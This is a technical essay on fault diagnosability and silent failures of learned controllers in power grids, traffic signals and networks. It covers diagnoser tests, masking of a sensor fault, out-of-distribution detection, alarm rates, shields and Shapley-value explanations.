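If the controller stops the pump before closing the valve, flow stops whether or not the valve closes, so a stuck valve can stay hidden for as long as the controller keeps that order. If it closes the valve while the pump is still running, continued flow means that the valve is stuck. Both controllers meet the demand equally well. Sampath and colleagues complained that engineers usually design the controller first and add the diagnostic system afterwards, so they may unknowingly choose the order that hides the fault.

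They also worked out how to restrict a controller just enough to keep its faults diagnosable. Their solution still allows the bad order, as long as the controller starts the pump before opening the valve in the next cycle. Flow through a supposedly closed valve then reveals the fault.

### How engineers check a design

The original test builds a second machine called the diagnoser. After each observable event, the diagnoser lists every state the system could be in and tags each one by whether the fault occurred on the way there. After the bad order of commands, the list contains a closed valve tagged as fault-free and a stuck valve tagged as faulty. The diagnoser reports a fault only when every state on the list is tagged as faulty. The fault is undiagnosable if the diagnoser can cycle forever through lists that contain both tags and match both a faulty and a fault-free loop of the real system.

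The diagnoser for the pump and valve has 32 states. The number of states can grow exponentially with system size (Cassez, 2010, *The Complexity of Codiagnosability for Discrete Event and Timed Systems*), because the diagnoser may need a separate state for each combination of possibilities.

In the early 2000s, two groups independently found a test that doesn't require a diagnoser. It runs two copies of the system side by side and forces them to agree on every observable event. The fault may occur in one copy but never in the other. If the pair can continue forever after the fault, then two endless runs look identical although only one contains the fault, so the fault is not diagnosable. If the copies always reach a point where they can no longer agree, it is diagnosable. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) confirms that the size of this construction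 grows only with the square of the system's size, so a system with 1,000 states has about a million pairs of states. When a fault is not diagnosable, the test also produces the two matching runs, which engineers can use to see where another sensor would help.

The common versions of the test assume that the system never halts and never runs forever without an observable event. *A remark on diagnosability verification* (Zhang, 2026) gives a small system that breaks both assumptions and that the test wrongly classifies as undiagnosable. One supposed remedy, adding an invisible loop wherever the system can halt, sometimes changes whether the system is diagnosable. *Revisiting delayed strong detectability of discrete-event systems* (2019) describes a polynomial-time test that needs neither assumption. The second assumption fails in practice when an alarm program gets caught in an endless loop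 without producing an observable event, as FirstEnergy's did.

All these tests also depend on a correct model that includes the fault in question, so they can't cover interactions nobody has thought of.

### Several control rooms

A large grid has many control rooms, and each monitors only part of it. A fault is codiagnosable if, whenever it occurs, at least one site can identify it using only its own signals. It need not be the same site each time. *Decentralized Failure Diagnosis of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* gives an example in which neither of two sites can reliably detect a fault alone, but the two together can.

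Separate sites can also fail to identify a fault that a single observer with all their signals would identify. If five control rooms had each seen the current on only one of the five lines past San Onofre in 2011, none of them could normally have told that the total was too high, but anyone with all five readings could have added them up.

Checking codiagnosability takes much more computation. The test needs one faulty copy of the system and a separate healthy copy for each site, because the faulty run may look like a different fault-free run at each site. With 1,000 states and three sites, there can be up to 1,000⁴, or a trillion, combinations. Cassez proved that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, so most computer scientists believe no polynomial-time method for it exists. A 2011 paper claimed to have one, but Zhang showed that the method takes exponential time.

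Communication between sites helps only if it is prompt enough. Lafortune and colleagues report that in one version of the problem, where messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, no algorithm can decide every case. Researchers are still working on late signals, for instance in *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* (2026).

Codiagnosability theory optimistically assumes that each site has a correct model of the entire system, even though the site sees only its own signals. In Spain in April 2025, the national control room did not have the settings of every relay at every solar plant. A fault could therefore have been codiagnosable under the theory even though no control room was able to find it.

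### Voltages and other continuous quantities

Voltages and traffic densities vary continuously, and every measurement of them contains some error. Power grids are also hybrid systems, which *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) defines as systems that can switch between several modes of continuous dynamics. A grid switches modes each time a breaker opens.

Zhong, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Diagnosability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, adapt the definition by adding a tolerance δ for measurement error and a deadline of *K* time steps. Suppose that a fault occurs at step *k*. Compare the outputs *y* of the faulty run with the outputs *ŷ* of any run that stays fault-free up to step *k* + *K*. The fault is diagnosable if, for every such pair,

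|*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*| > δ for some step *i* ≤ *k* + *K*.

If the system takes one measurement a minute and operators have ten minutes, *K* can be at most 10. This version therefore suits a time limit better than a count of events does.

One way to check the condition is to divide the range of each quantity into levels and treat each combination of levels as a state. Ten quantities with 100 levels each give 10²⁰ states. Zhong and colleagues avoid listing states by looking for a barrier certificate. They again run two copies of the system and count the steps since the fault. The certificate is a function that is at most zero for every starting pair and positive for every pair that has matched beyond the deadline, and the dynamics can never take a pair from the first group to the second. Finding such a function proves that no faulty run can pass for a healthy one beyond the deadline. If they don't find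 one, the question stays open unless they find a similar certificate that the fault is undiagnosable.

Their method needs the system's equations and a limit on the measurement error. It also treats faults as permanent.

### A sensor fault that the controller hides

This example is hypothetical, but its parts are ordinary. A transformer supplies a district. A sensor measures the voltage as a percentage of its nominal value, and a regulator corrects the voltage in steps of 0.625 percent by moving a switch on the transformer called a tap changer. Solar inverters in the district can also lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power.

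The control room receives a log of the tap moves, but not the sensor reading or any data from the inverters. One alarm sounds after more than three tap moves in ten minutes, and another sounds if the sensor reading goes above 105 or below 95 percent. Assume that the real voltage in this district never changes by more than three steps, or 1.875 percent, in ten minutes.

One morning, the sensor suddenly starts to read 2.5 percent high. The true voltage is 100, but the reading is 102.5. A rule-based regulator lowers the voltage until the reading is back at 100, which takes

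2.5 / 0.625 = 4 moves.

The fourth move sets off the alarm. No fault-free run includes four moves in ten minutes, so the alarm is enough to identify the fault, provided someone knows what it means.

Now suppose a learned controller has the same job. Its designers penalised tap moves in training because each one wears the switch. It makes two moves, which lower the voltage by 1.25 percent, and has the inverters absorb enough reactive power to lower it by the remaining 1.25 percent. The reading returns to 100 and no alarm sounds. The log shows two tap moves, as it does on any morning when the real voltage rises a little. Everything later in the log can also match ordinary operation, so the fault is undiagnosable.

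| Controller | Tap moves | Left to inverters | Alarm | Final reading | True voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, tap changer only | 4 | 0 | Yes | 100 | 97.5 |
| Learned | 2 | 1.25 | No | 100 | 97.5 |
| Rule-based, tap changer and inverters | 2 | 1.25 | No | 100 | 97.5 |

All three controllers leave the district with too little voltage because they correct an error that exists only in the sensor. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) makes the same point about the current in a hydrogen-producing machine. If the design ignores a sensor fault, the measured current settles at its target but the real current does not. In the district, a further dip of 3 percent would take customers' voltage to 94.5 percent while the sensor read 97 percent, and the control room would receive no alarm.

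A second voltage meter at the transformer would make the fault diagnosable again, without any change to the learned controller. It would read about 97.5 while the original sensor read 100. If healthy meters are accurate to within 0.5, two of them can differ by at most 1, so a gap of about 2.5 would show that at least one is faulty. Engineers would need a third meter to tell which one.

A cheaper remedy may be to report the inverters' reactive power to the control room. Operators would then see a total correction of 2.5 percent, which is more than the real voltage ever changes in ten minutes. An alarm could use that total instead of the number of tap moves.

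The rule in the last row of the table allows at most two tap moves in ten minutes and leaves any further correction to the inverters. An engineer could write it in one sentence that anyone could read, yet it would hide the fault as well as the learned controller does. Both hide the fault because they rely on a second means of correction that the control room can't see.

The simple regulator's advantage also depends on the fault being sudden. If the sensor had drifted by 2.5 percent over a month, the regulator would have made its four moves days apart and the alarm would not have sounded. Lafortune and colleagues note that the theory's founders had abrupt faults in mind, such as a valve that sticks, and left slow sensor drift to other methods.

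### Masking in conventional and neural control

Engineers knew about this kind of masking before anyone proposed neural controllers for grids. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013), which tested detection methods on a helicopter model with a conventional controller, notes that feedback generally weakens the effect of a fault, making it harder to detect. Some designs deliberately hide faults from the controller. *Fault-tolerant control under controller-driven sampling using virtual actuator strategy* (2013) describes "fault hiding", in which an extra block adjusts the signals so that the plant appears healthy to the controller. But that design hides the fault only after a diagnostic system has correctly identified it.

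*Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) describes a neural controller that compensates for faults without waiting for a diagnosis. Adding an optional module that estimates the fault reduces the remaining error. Fast compensation is valuable when a fault must be handled within seconds. Over hours, though, faults may accumulate without operators knowing about them while the plant keeps running well.

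The usual way to detect a fault behind an active controller is to compare each measurement with what a model of the plant predicts from the controller's actions. In a simulation, *The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems* (2024) added a bias of about 0.025 to one sensor, detected it with a threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and reconfigured the controller to compensate. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) derives conditions under which this comparison is sufficient for detection even while the controller is reacting to the fault.

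Both depend on a good model. In the district example, a biased sensor and a sunny morning would look the same under a model that left out rooftop solar power. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) instead proposes feeding small test signals into a controlled system and identifying the fault from the response, while disturbing the system as little as possible. This suits faults that change how the system responds, but it would probably miss a constant sensor offset, which would not change the response.

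Learned controllers may still hide more faults in practice than written ones do. Training rewards a controller for keeping the voltage steady and sparing the equipment, but usually not for leaving evidence in the log. If two strategies score equally well, as the two orders of commands for the pump would, training may settle on either. Designers of a written controller can make the same mistake, but they chose the order and can reconsider it. This is a conjecture about how people design rewards, and they could address the problem by rewarding evidence in the log or forbidding sequences that hide known faults.

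### Signals and understanding

Diagnosability concerns what the signals contain, while opacity concerns what a particular person can make of them. (Lafortune and colleagues use "opacity" for something else, a security property under which an outsider can never be sure that a system has entered a secret state.)

Operators can fail to diagnose a fault even when the available signals are enough to identify it. At Three Mile Island, an ideal observer would have deduced from the panel that the coolant was boiling, but the people on shift did not. A fault can also be undiagnosable when everyone understands the controller, as with the tap changer, whose rule fits in one sentence. And an operator with two voltage meters can discover that one is wrong without understanding the neural network that acts on their readings.

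If a faulty run and a healthy run produce exactly the same signals, a program that computes explanations from those signals and the network's parameters will give the same explanation for both. The operator of the learned voltage controller might read that it made two tap moves because the voltage was high. That would describe the network accurately but wouldn't help the operator find the broken sensor. An explanation that also reported how much reactive power the controller had requested could help, but the benefit would come from the extra measurement, which the control room could have displayed anyway. A detector of unfamiliar states might not help either, because 102.5 percent is an ordinary reading.

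### What is missing for neural controllers

The tests need a model of the closed loop, meaning the plant and its controller together. Sampath and colleagues could draw the controller for the pump and valve as a diagram with a few states, but a neural controller for a grid may read hundreds of measurements. If it read 300 line flows and engineers divided each into only ten levels, they would have to work out which actions the network might take in each of 10³⁰⁰ cells. Barrier certificates don't require these cells, but they do require usable equations for the whole loop. Zhong and colleagues search for the certificates in two ways. One of them, sum-of-squares programming, works on polynomials, and most neural networks are not polynomials.

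A proof of diagnosability covers one closed loop, and retraining the network creates a different one, so engineers would have to repeat the proof after every update. The retrained network might meet the demand as well as before but issue commands in an order that no longer lets operators identify a fault.

Stability guarantees, on which control theorists have made more progress, don't ensure that a fault can be identified. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024) mathematically describes every stable way a controlled system can respond, for use in designing neural controllers. Stable controllers can still leave very different evidence of a fault. All three voltage controllers in the example are stable, but only one sets off the alarm.

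Some recent work supplies parts of what is needed. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) trains a neural model of a plant on data recorded while a controller is running, with an extra signal added to the controller's commands. This is useful for a grid, where nobody can switch off the controls to collect cleaner data. Engineers would still have to combine the plant model with the controller and add the faults they want to test. The hydrogen study estimates and corrects a sensor fault without a plant model, but it deals with a single controlled current.

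There seems to be no published proof of diagnosability for a power grid, road network or communication network under a neural controller. Without one, engineers can still use a simulator to look for faults that the logs can't identify. They can run the trained controller many times with and without a given fault, then look for a faulty run and a fault-free run whose logs match to within measurement error. Such a pair shows that the log can't identify the fault by the end of those runs, and suggests which measurement to add. If they find none, the fault may still be undiagnosable in a situation they did not simulate.

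## Failure outside the training data without an alarm

Before operators can diagnose a failure, they have to notice it. At Three Mile Island that took only seconds, because alarms went off. A learned controller in conditions unlike those it was trained on may choose bad actions without setting off any alarm. Operators then lose part of the available time before they start looking for a cause.

### What counts as an unfamiliar state

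An out-of-distribution state is an operating state unlike those a controller was trained on. A transmission line built after training will create such states, as will a new housing estate that changes where a city's traffic comes from.

A rare state that training did include poses a different problem. If a double line outage occurs on 5 of 100,000 simulated days, the controller has a little data on it, but mistakes on those days hardly lower the average reward. Engineers can correct this by simulating more double outages, but they can't simulate a state nobody has thought of.

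A sensor fault can leave the grid in a familiar state while the controller receives a false reading, as with the voltage sensor that read 2.5 percent high. An attacker deliberately introduces false readings or difficult conditions, and may keep each reading within its usual range. These cases overlap, since a dead sensor that sends only zeros also produces an observation that may not have been in the training data. Operators who get an alarm for an unfamiliar observation still have to work out whether to retrain the controller, replace a sensor or look for an intruder.

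### Why a network always returns an action

A neural network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and passes them through simple functions. The most common is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. These operations work on any numbers at all, so the network returns an action for any input. If it chooses among several actions, a last step called softmax turns their scores *f* into probabilities that add up to 1:

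*p*ₖ = exp(*f*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)

People often read a network's largest output as its confidence. In a controller trained by reinforcement learning, that output measures how strongly the policy favours an action, not the probability that the action will work.

A classifier's top probability can rise as the input moves away from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) explains how this happens in ReLU networks. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. An input that is repeatedly scaled up eventually enters a region that it never leaves. As scaling continues, the gap between the best score and the others grows without limit, and the top probability approaches 1.

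Suppose a policy trained on line loadings of up to 100 percent has to decide whether to switch a line. Its score for switching exceeds its score for not switching by 0.05 for each percentage point of loading above 80. At a loading of 100 percent, the difference is 1 and the policy's confidence in switching is 73 percent. The difference grows to 3 at 140 percent and 6 at 200 percent, which raises the confidence to 95 and 99.8 percent, although no training example supports either of these higher confidences.

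Hein and colleagues proved this for almost every direction in which an input can grow, under a mild condition on the weights, so no check on the network's output alone can identify such inputs. The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but voltages and loadings have physical limits, so it doesn't prove that confidence will be high in unfamiliar states on a real grid. It also gives no reason to expect confidence to fall there. Other designs avoid the problem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra output class that dominates far from the training data. This helps little when a new state is numerically close to the old ones and differs only in how the grid will respond.

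### Learned power-flow models on altered grids

To choose a safe action, an operator or controller has to know how power will flow afterwards. Conventional solvers calculate this by solving the physical equations in repeated steps, and if the steps don't converge, the user sees that the solver has found no answer. A learned power-flow model produces its answer in a single pass, with no such signal. In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) tested three of these models, GENCO, LUMINA and GridSFM, against a conventional solver, and also compared them with the DC approximation, a simplified linear calculation that any useful model should beat.

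On a grid with 118 connection points, or buses, the error of a GENCO model tuned to that grid grew up to 5.5 times after lines were removed and up to 20 times after one was added, though the model remained more accurate than the DC approximation. GENCO's training data had included outages but no new lines. Jolotia and Pareek explain that outages are poor preparation for new lines because, in the DC approximation, each line adds a positive term to the matrix that describes the grid, and an outage takes a term away. No mixture of outage cases can therefore contain more than the original grid did, so a new line always requires extrapolation.

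In a test where GridSFM set the generators on a 2,000-bus grid, adding a short, heavily loaded line raised nearby generators' violations of their reactive-power limits from 23 to 482 percent of the permitted range. The error in generation cost, the measure that GridSFM's developers had reported, stayed at 1.1 percent and did not reveal the increase.

LUMINA's failure was even harder to detect. Jolotia and Pareek lengthened 12 lines of the 118-bus grid in steps. At the original length, LUMINA was five times as accurate as the DC approximation, but at six times that length, its error was 1.8 times the approximation's. LUMINA's inputs leave out the electrical properties of the lines, so its predictions stayed the same as the lines got longer. Checking whether the predicted flows balanced, which doesn't require knowing the right answer, would not have warned an operator, because the imbalance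 stayed at 136 MW throughout.

GridSFM kept producing answers when demand was 10 percent above the highest level for which any solution exists. When a conventional solver was started from those answers, it failed to converge in 40 percent of cases. Running the solver as a check can expose some silent failures, but it uses some of the computing time that the learned model was meant to save.

More varied training data helps only if it varies in the right ways. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) trained three models on grids of 30, 57 and 118 buses and tested them on an unseen 500-bus grid. Models trained on all three small grids together did about as well as those trained on the best one alone, and clearly worse than models trained on the large grid. Randomly varying the lines' electrical properties improved one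 model by up to 54.6 percent, but randomly removing lines and generators made two of the three worse in some tests.

These models predict flows and generator settings but don't operate a grid. There is less evidence on controllers that do. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, trained an agent on a simulated 14-bus grid and then forced line outages. The agent kept the grid running for about 50 of 200 steps on average. However, an agent of the same kind kept a much larger grid running for all 200 steps, though it had not trained on that grid. The paper still contains placeholder text about its missing charts, and its results deserve little weight until someone repeats them.

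### Traffic signals when demand changes

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) compares learned policies with actuated control at one simulated four-way intersection. Actuated control uses rules to extend or end a green light as vehicles pass detectors. One learned policy trained on a single demand pattern and another on three. On a pattern that both had trained on, each cut average delay by 11 to 32 percent relative to actuated control, depending on the traffic movement.

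Under the least similar new pattern, the narrowly trained policy performed worse than actuated control for eastbound traffic going straight or turning left. The policy trained on three patterns still outperformed actuated control for most movements, but slightly lengthened the wait for two left turns that only 60 vehicles an hour used. The learned policies were at a disadvantage because Kwesiga and colleagues retuned the actuated signals for each test pattern but did not retrain the policies. Both methods might do worse in a city that left its old signal timings in place.

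Few studies test signal policies under systematic shifts in demand, according to *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026). Kwesiga and colleagues left sensor failures to future work. *MDRC* (2026) addresses them with a generative model that reconstructs missing readings before they reach the signal controller. Its developers tested it on an hour of real roadside measurements with half the detector channels switched off. The model runs only after something else has detected the corruption, so it can't help with unnoticed failures.

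### Streaming and congestion control on unfamiliar networks

A video player repeatedly chooses the picture quality for the next few seconds of video, and playback stalls if the quality is too high for the connection. He and Liu (2026), in *NSMA*, compared two learned policies for this task, Pensieve and MERINA, with a rule called RobustMPC. The policies kept their lead over the rule on broadband records whose average speed and variability differed from the training data. The lead disappeared when He and Liu shuffled the order of the training records, which left the mean and variance unchanged.

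The policies' performance fell to about the rule's level, not below it. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, because shuffling destroys the patterns any policy needs to predict the next few seconds. Still, a monitor that checked only mean and variance would have raised an alarm for the harmless data but not for the shuffled data.

Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, deliberately searched for conditions in which a learned controller does badly and a known method does well. For a sequence of network conditions *e*, they define the controller's regret as

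*R*(*e*) = (reward of the best reference method in *e*) − (reward of the controller in *e*).

A search that excluded outages in which every method fails found conditions in which the congestion controller Sage, the load balancer Park and Pensieve each lost between 43 and 64 percent of the achievable performance. On ordinary test data, Sage's gap was 1.7 percent and Park's was 0.3 percent. In one case, when a fast link dropped occasional packets, Sage treated the losses as congestion and slowed down sharply. Its throughput was 94 percent lower than that of BBR, a hand-written controller, on the same link.

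Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, reached a more favourable conclusion about learned controllers. They trained an adversary to vary the bandwidth in ways that would hurt each congestion controller as much as possible. The two learned controllers lost 7 and 12 percent of their bandwidth utilisation, while four hand-written ones lost between 17 and 30 percent. The two studies are compatible because Hè and colleagues compared a controller with the best alternative, while Chen and colleagues compared each controller with its own normal performance. The studies also tested different controllers, and one of Chen's two learned controllers was trained with formal verification to keep it stable under unforeseen inputs.

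Other results are mixed. *Grounding Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies in Network Control* (2025) found that one learned streaming policy scored 5.9 percent below a rule in an unfamiliar setting. In *SABR* (2025), a learned policy ranked above the rules on unseen datasets. Both papers propose new learned methods, so neither is a neutral test. On these figures, learned controllers don't generally do worse than rules in unfamiliar conditions, but their average scores are little help in predicting where they will fail.

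### Detecting an unfamiliar state

To build the simplest detector, engineers store the training observations, rescale each quantity by its normal variation, and compute how far a new observation lies from its nearest neighbours. They set the threshold so that, say, 1 percent of familiar observations exceed it. A density detector instead fits a probability model to the training data and raises an alarm when a new observation has a low probability. Checking each quantity separately would miss unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as full solar output at eleven o'clock at night.

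Many detectors measure distance between the network's internal features instead of its raw inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that an input from a new distribution can still produce ordinary features, because the network may have learned to ignore whatever is different about it. LUMINA is an extreme case because its inputs omit the line properties, so a detector that used the same inputs would give the same result for a line of any length.

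Another approach is to train several networks from different random starting points and raise an alarm when they disagree. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applied this to Pensieve, using one group of networks that choose actions and another that estimate future reward. However, networks with the same design and training data can agree on a wrong action.

Conformal prediction attaches an error margin to a prediction. Engineers set aside, for example, 999 cases that the network did not train on, compute its error on each and use the 990th smallest error as the margin. If the next case comes from the same source as those 999, its error will stay within the margin with a probability of at least 99 percent. But an out-of-distribution state comes from a different source, so the guarantee doesn't hold when operators need it. In this simple version, the margin is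 also the same in every state, which could falsely reassure them. Engineers can apply the same ranking to a detector's distance scores. This limits the false alarm rate in familiar conditions but doesn't ensure that the detector recognizes unfamiliar ones.

Some of these limits apply to every detector. Let *d* be the largest difference between the probability of any set of observations under familiar conditions and its probability under new ones. A detector with a false-alarm rate α can catch at most a share α + *d* of the new observations. If the two conditions mostly produce the same readings, so that *d* is 20 percent, a detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate catches at most 21 percent of the new observations in a single check. Further checks add evidence but take time.

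A detector's designer also doesn't know what the new conditions will be. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proved that no algorithm can learn to detect such conditions reliably in certain settings, and showed when learning is possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) turned several negative results into positive ones by using a weaker definition of learnability. Roughly, the amount of data needed may then depend on the particular problem, so an engineer may still be unable to tell how much a given grid requires.

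### The alarm arithmetic

Suppose a detector checks a grid every five minutes. That makes 12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120 checks a year. Ten of them fall in truly new states, and the detector catches nine. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the other 105,110 checks produce about 1,050 false alarms, or nearly three a day. Of all its alarms,

9 / (9 + 1,051) ≈ 0.8 percent

are true. A dispatcher who investigated every one would find nothing wrong more than 99 times in 100, and would probably soon stop looking hard.

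| False-alarm rate per check | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,051 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 105 | 7.9% |
| 0.01% | 11 | 46% |

The lower rows assume that the detector still catches nine of the ten, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold misses more. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut false alarms to about 11 a year if they were independent, but that is unlikely, since a heatwave can make every reading unusual for a week. Waiting for the second alarm would also take five minutes when only ten may be available.

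False alarms are much less of a problem if no person has to respond to them. If each one switches control to a simple rule for five minutes, the rule controls the system for about 88 hours a year. This has little downside as long as the rule is adequate and the switching itself does no harm.

### Shields and fallback

A runtime shield tests the proposed action instead of the state. Malik's shield simulates each action one step ahead and replaces it with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98 percent of its limit. After forced outages, the shield extended the agent's average run from 50 to 158 steps. The highest line loading still averaged 114 percent, perhaps because doing nothing does not relieve a line that is already overloaded. A one-step simulation can also miss problems that build up slowly. If the simulator's model of the grid is missing a new line, the shield will err in the same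 unfamiliar state as the controller.

Hè and colleagues built a shield from written rules, which they derived by comparing each failing controller with the method that had succeeded in the same conditions. The rules take the form "if these readings pass these thresholds, send faster", and operators can read every one. The first set closed 79 to 85 percent of the gaps their search had found. When no rule matches, the shield leaves the controller's action alone. This preserves the controller's normal performance, but the shield may not catch a new kind of failure.

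Fallback hands control to a simpler, trusted controller or a human operator. In *Online Safety Assurance*, a rule based on how much video the player had stored took over from Pensieve when a detector raised an alarm. Even in familiar conditions, where nothing was wrong, the combination performed worse than Pensieve alone, though better than the rule alone. A human fallback is limited by the time available to respond, including when a grid agent is trained to call the dispatcher. The fallback also has to start from the state in which the learned controller left the system, which may be outside the conditions the fallback was designed for.

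### Whether the limits of rules are better known

Fixed rules also fail without an alarm outside their design conditions. *NetRL* (2026) tested BOLA, a fixed streaming rule, on two sets of harder network conditions, and BOLA's quality score fell from 0.72 to 0.42 on one and 0.56 on the other. The separation scheme at San Onofre opened its lines in 2011 as specified, in a situation whose consequences the scheme's owner had never studied.

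The difference is how easily an engineer can find the limits beforehand. The remedial action scheme in the earlier valley example assumes that each line can carry 1,200 MW. On a hot day a line may safely carry only 1,100 MW, so if one line fails during heavy exports, the scheme leaves the other overloaded by 100 MW. No alarm warns that the 1,200 MW figure is out of date, but an engineer who thinks to check it can find the overload by simple subtraction.

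For a learned controller, the nearest equivalent is a record of its training conditions, which is useful. LUMINA's training covered demand of up to 1.01 times the normal level and GridSFM's up to 1.20 times, and LUMINA's errors grew faster than GridSFM's as demand rose. But staying within the training range does not guarantee accuracy. Jolotia and Pareek found that LUMINA's error was 17 times that of the DC approximation on an unseen grid whose size and four other properties all lay within LUMINA's training range.

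Engineers can search for the controller's real limits, as Hè and colleagues did. Their method puts a lower bound on how badly the controller can fail, but the search covers only the conditions engineers specify.

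## Explanations of a single controller's decisions

Even if engineers can't find all of a learned controller's limits in advance, operators can ask why it just acted as it did. The third premise of the argument for requiring explanations is that the answer can restore operators' ability to diagnose failures. Most available explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a method separate from the controller produces them after the decision.

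Suppose a learned controller connects a capacitor bank, a device that raises the voltage nearby. A post-hoc explanation might be that low voltage at one substation contributed most to the decision. With an interpretable controller, operators could read the rule itself, such as "connect the bank when the voltage falls below 95 percent", without a separate explanation method. A justification is a good reason for the action, such as bringing the voltage back within limits, and it can be true even if the controller reacted to something else. A forecast predicts what the controller will do next, such as whether it will disconnect the bank when demand falls tonight. A dispatcher planning the next hour needs the forecast, which a correct explanation of the last action may not provide.

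### Shapley values

In the 1950s, the American game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. To explain a network's output, engineers treat each measurement as a player and the output as the payoff. Let *v*(*S*) be the output when the network has only the measurements in a set *S*, out of *n* in total. The share of measurement *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

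where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. This amounts to adding the measurements one at a time, noting how much the output changes when *i* joins, and averaging that change over all possible orders. The shares always add up to the difference between the output with all the measurements and the output with none.

A network can't run with some of its inputs missing. SHAP, a widely used method for computing each input's share of a decision, therefore fills in the missing inputs with values drawn from data and averages the results, as *CS-SHAP* (2025) explains. The number of possible sets of inputs doubles with each extra input, so a controller with 37 inputs has about 137 billion. In practice, engineers estimate the shares from a sample of these sets.

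Hamilton and Papadopoulos (2023), in *Using SHAP Values and Machine Learning to Understand Trends*, applied SHAP to the critical clearing time, which is the longest a short circuit can last before generators fall out of step. They trained a separate model for each bus of a 39-bus test grid with wind power, using only measurements from before the fault so that operators would have time to act. SHAP gives each condition's contribution in seconds, the same unit as the prediction, so an engineer can read off how much each condition lengthens or shortens the clearing time. Kilembe, Hamilton and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Explainable machine learning*, used neural networks to model frequency behavior in different parts of a modified 39-bus grid. Detailed simulations indicated that SHAP had identified the important variables, and the researchers used those variables to derive simple rules for choosing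 which generators to run.

A false value in a less influential measurement may be more dangerous than one in a very influential measurement if it passes unnoticed. Chowdhury, Li and Wang (2026), in *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis*, trained a network to imitate the calculation that sets generators' output, then computed how strongly each load reading influenced the network's result. A false value in a very influential reading may be easy to catch because it no longer fits the other readings. They therefore divided each reading's influence by a measure of how easily a detector would notice a change in it. On grids of 30, 57 and 118 buses, this ratio identified vulnerable readings more accurately than influence alone.

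### An interaction that disappears

In this constructed example, two models give a grid an instability score between 0 and 1. Condition A is a heavily loaded line and condition B is a generator out of service.

| Conditions present | Score, first model | Score, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| B only | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With two conditions there are only two orders to average. In the first model, A raises the score by 0.2 if it comes first and by 0.7 if it comes second, so

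φ(A) = ½ (0.2 + 0.7) = 0.45 and φ(B) = ½ (0.1 + 0.6) = 0.35.

The shares add up to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. But A alone adds only 0.2 and B alone only 0.1. The remaining 0.5 arises because the two occur together:

0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5.

The Shapley formula splits this interaction equally between the two conditions, so the resulting shares don't show that it exists. In the second model the conditions don't interact, yet the shares are again 0.45 and 0.35.

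Suppose a dispatcher has to bring the score below 0.4. Under the first model, either relieving the line or restoring the generator would be enough, but under the second, the dispatcher would have to do both. The explanation is identical for both models. It leaves out the interaction, which is the kind of combination that Perrow blamed for normal accidents.

SHAP can also compute interactions separately, which Hamilton and Papadopoulos count among its advantages. For the first model, a separate calculation would give 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.5 for the pair. That works well for two conditions, but 37 measurements make 666 pairs and 7,770 groups of three, and somebody has to decide which to display. *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) argues that interactions among many inputs typically have a negligible effect on the shares. However, it averages their size over the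 data, so an interaction that matters in one state out of 10,000 would barely affect the average.

### Local surrogates and gradients

LIME, another common method, approximates the network near the current state with a simple formula. It creates many slightly altered copies *z* of the state, runs the network *f* on each, and fits a linear formula *g* that minimises

Σ *w*(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

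where the weight *w* is larger for copies closer to the original. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. Hamilton and Papadopoulos object that it is difficult to define what counts as nearby, and that a poor choice can lead to errors. LIME's linear formula also leaves out interactions.

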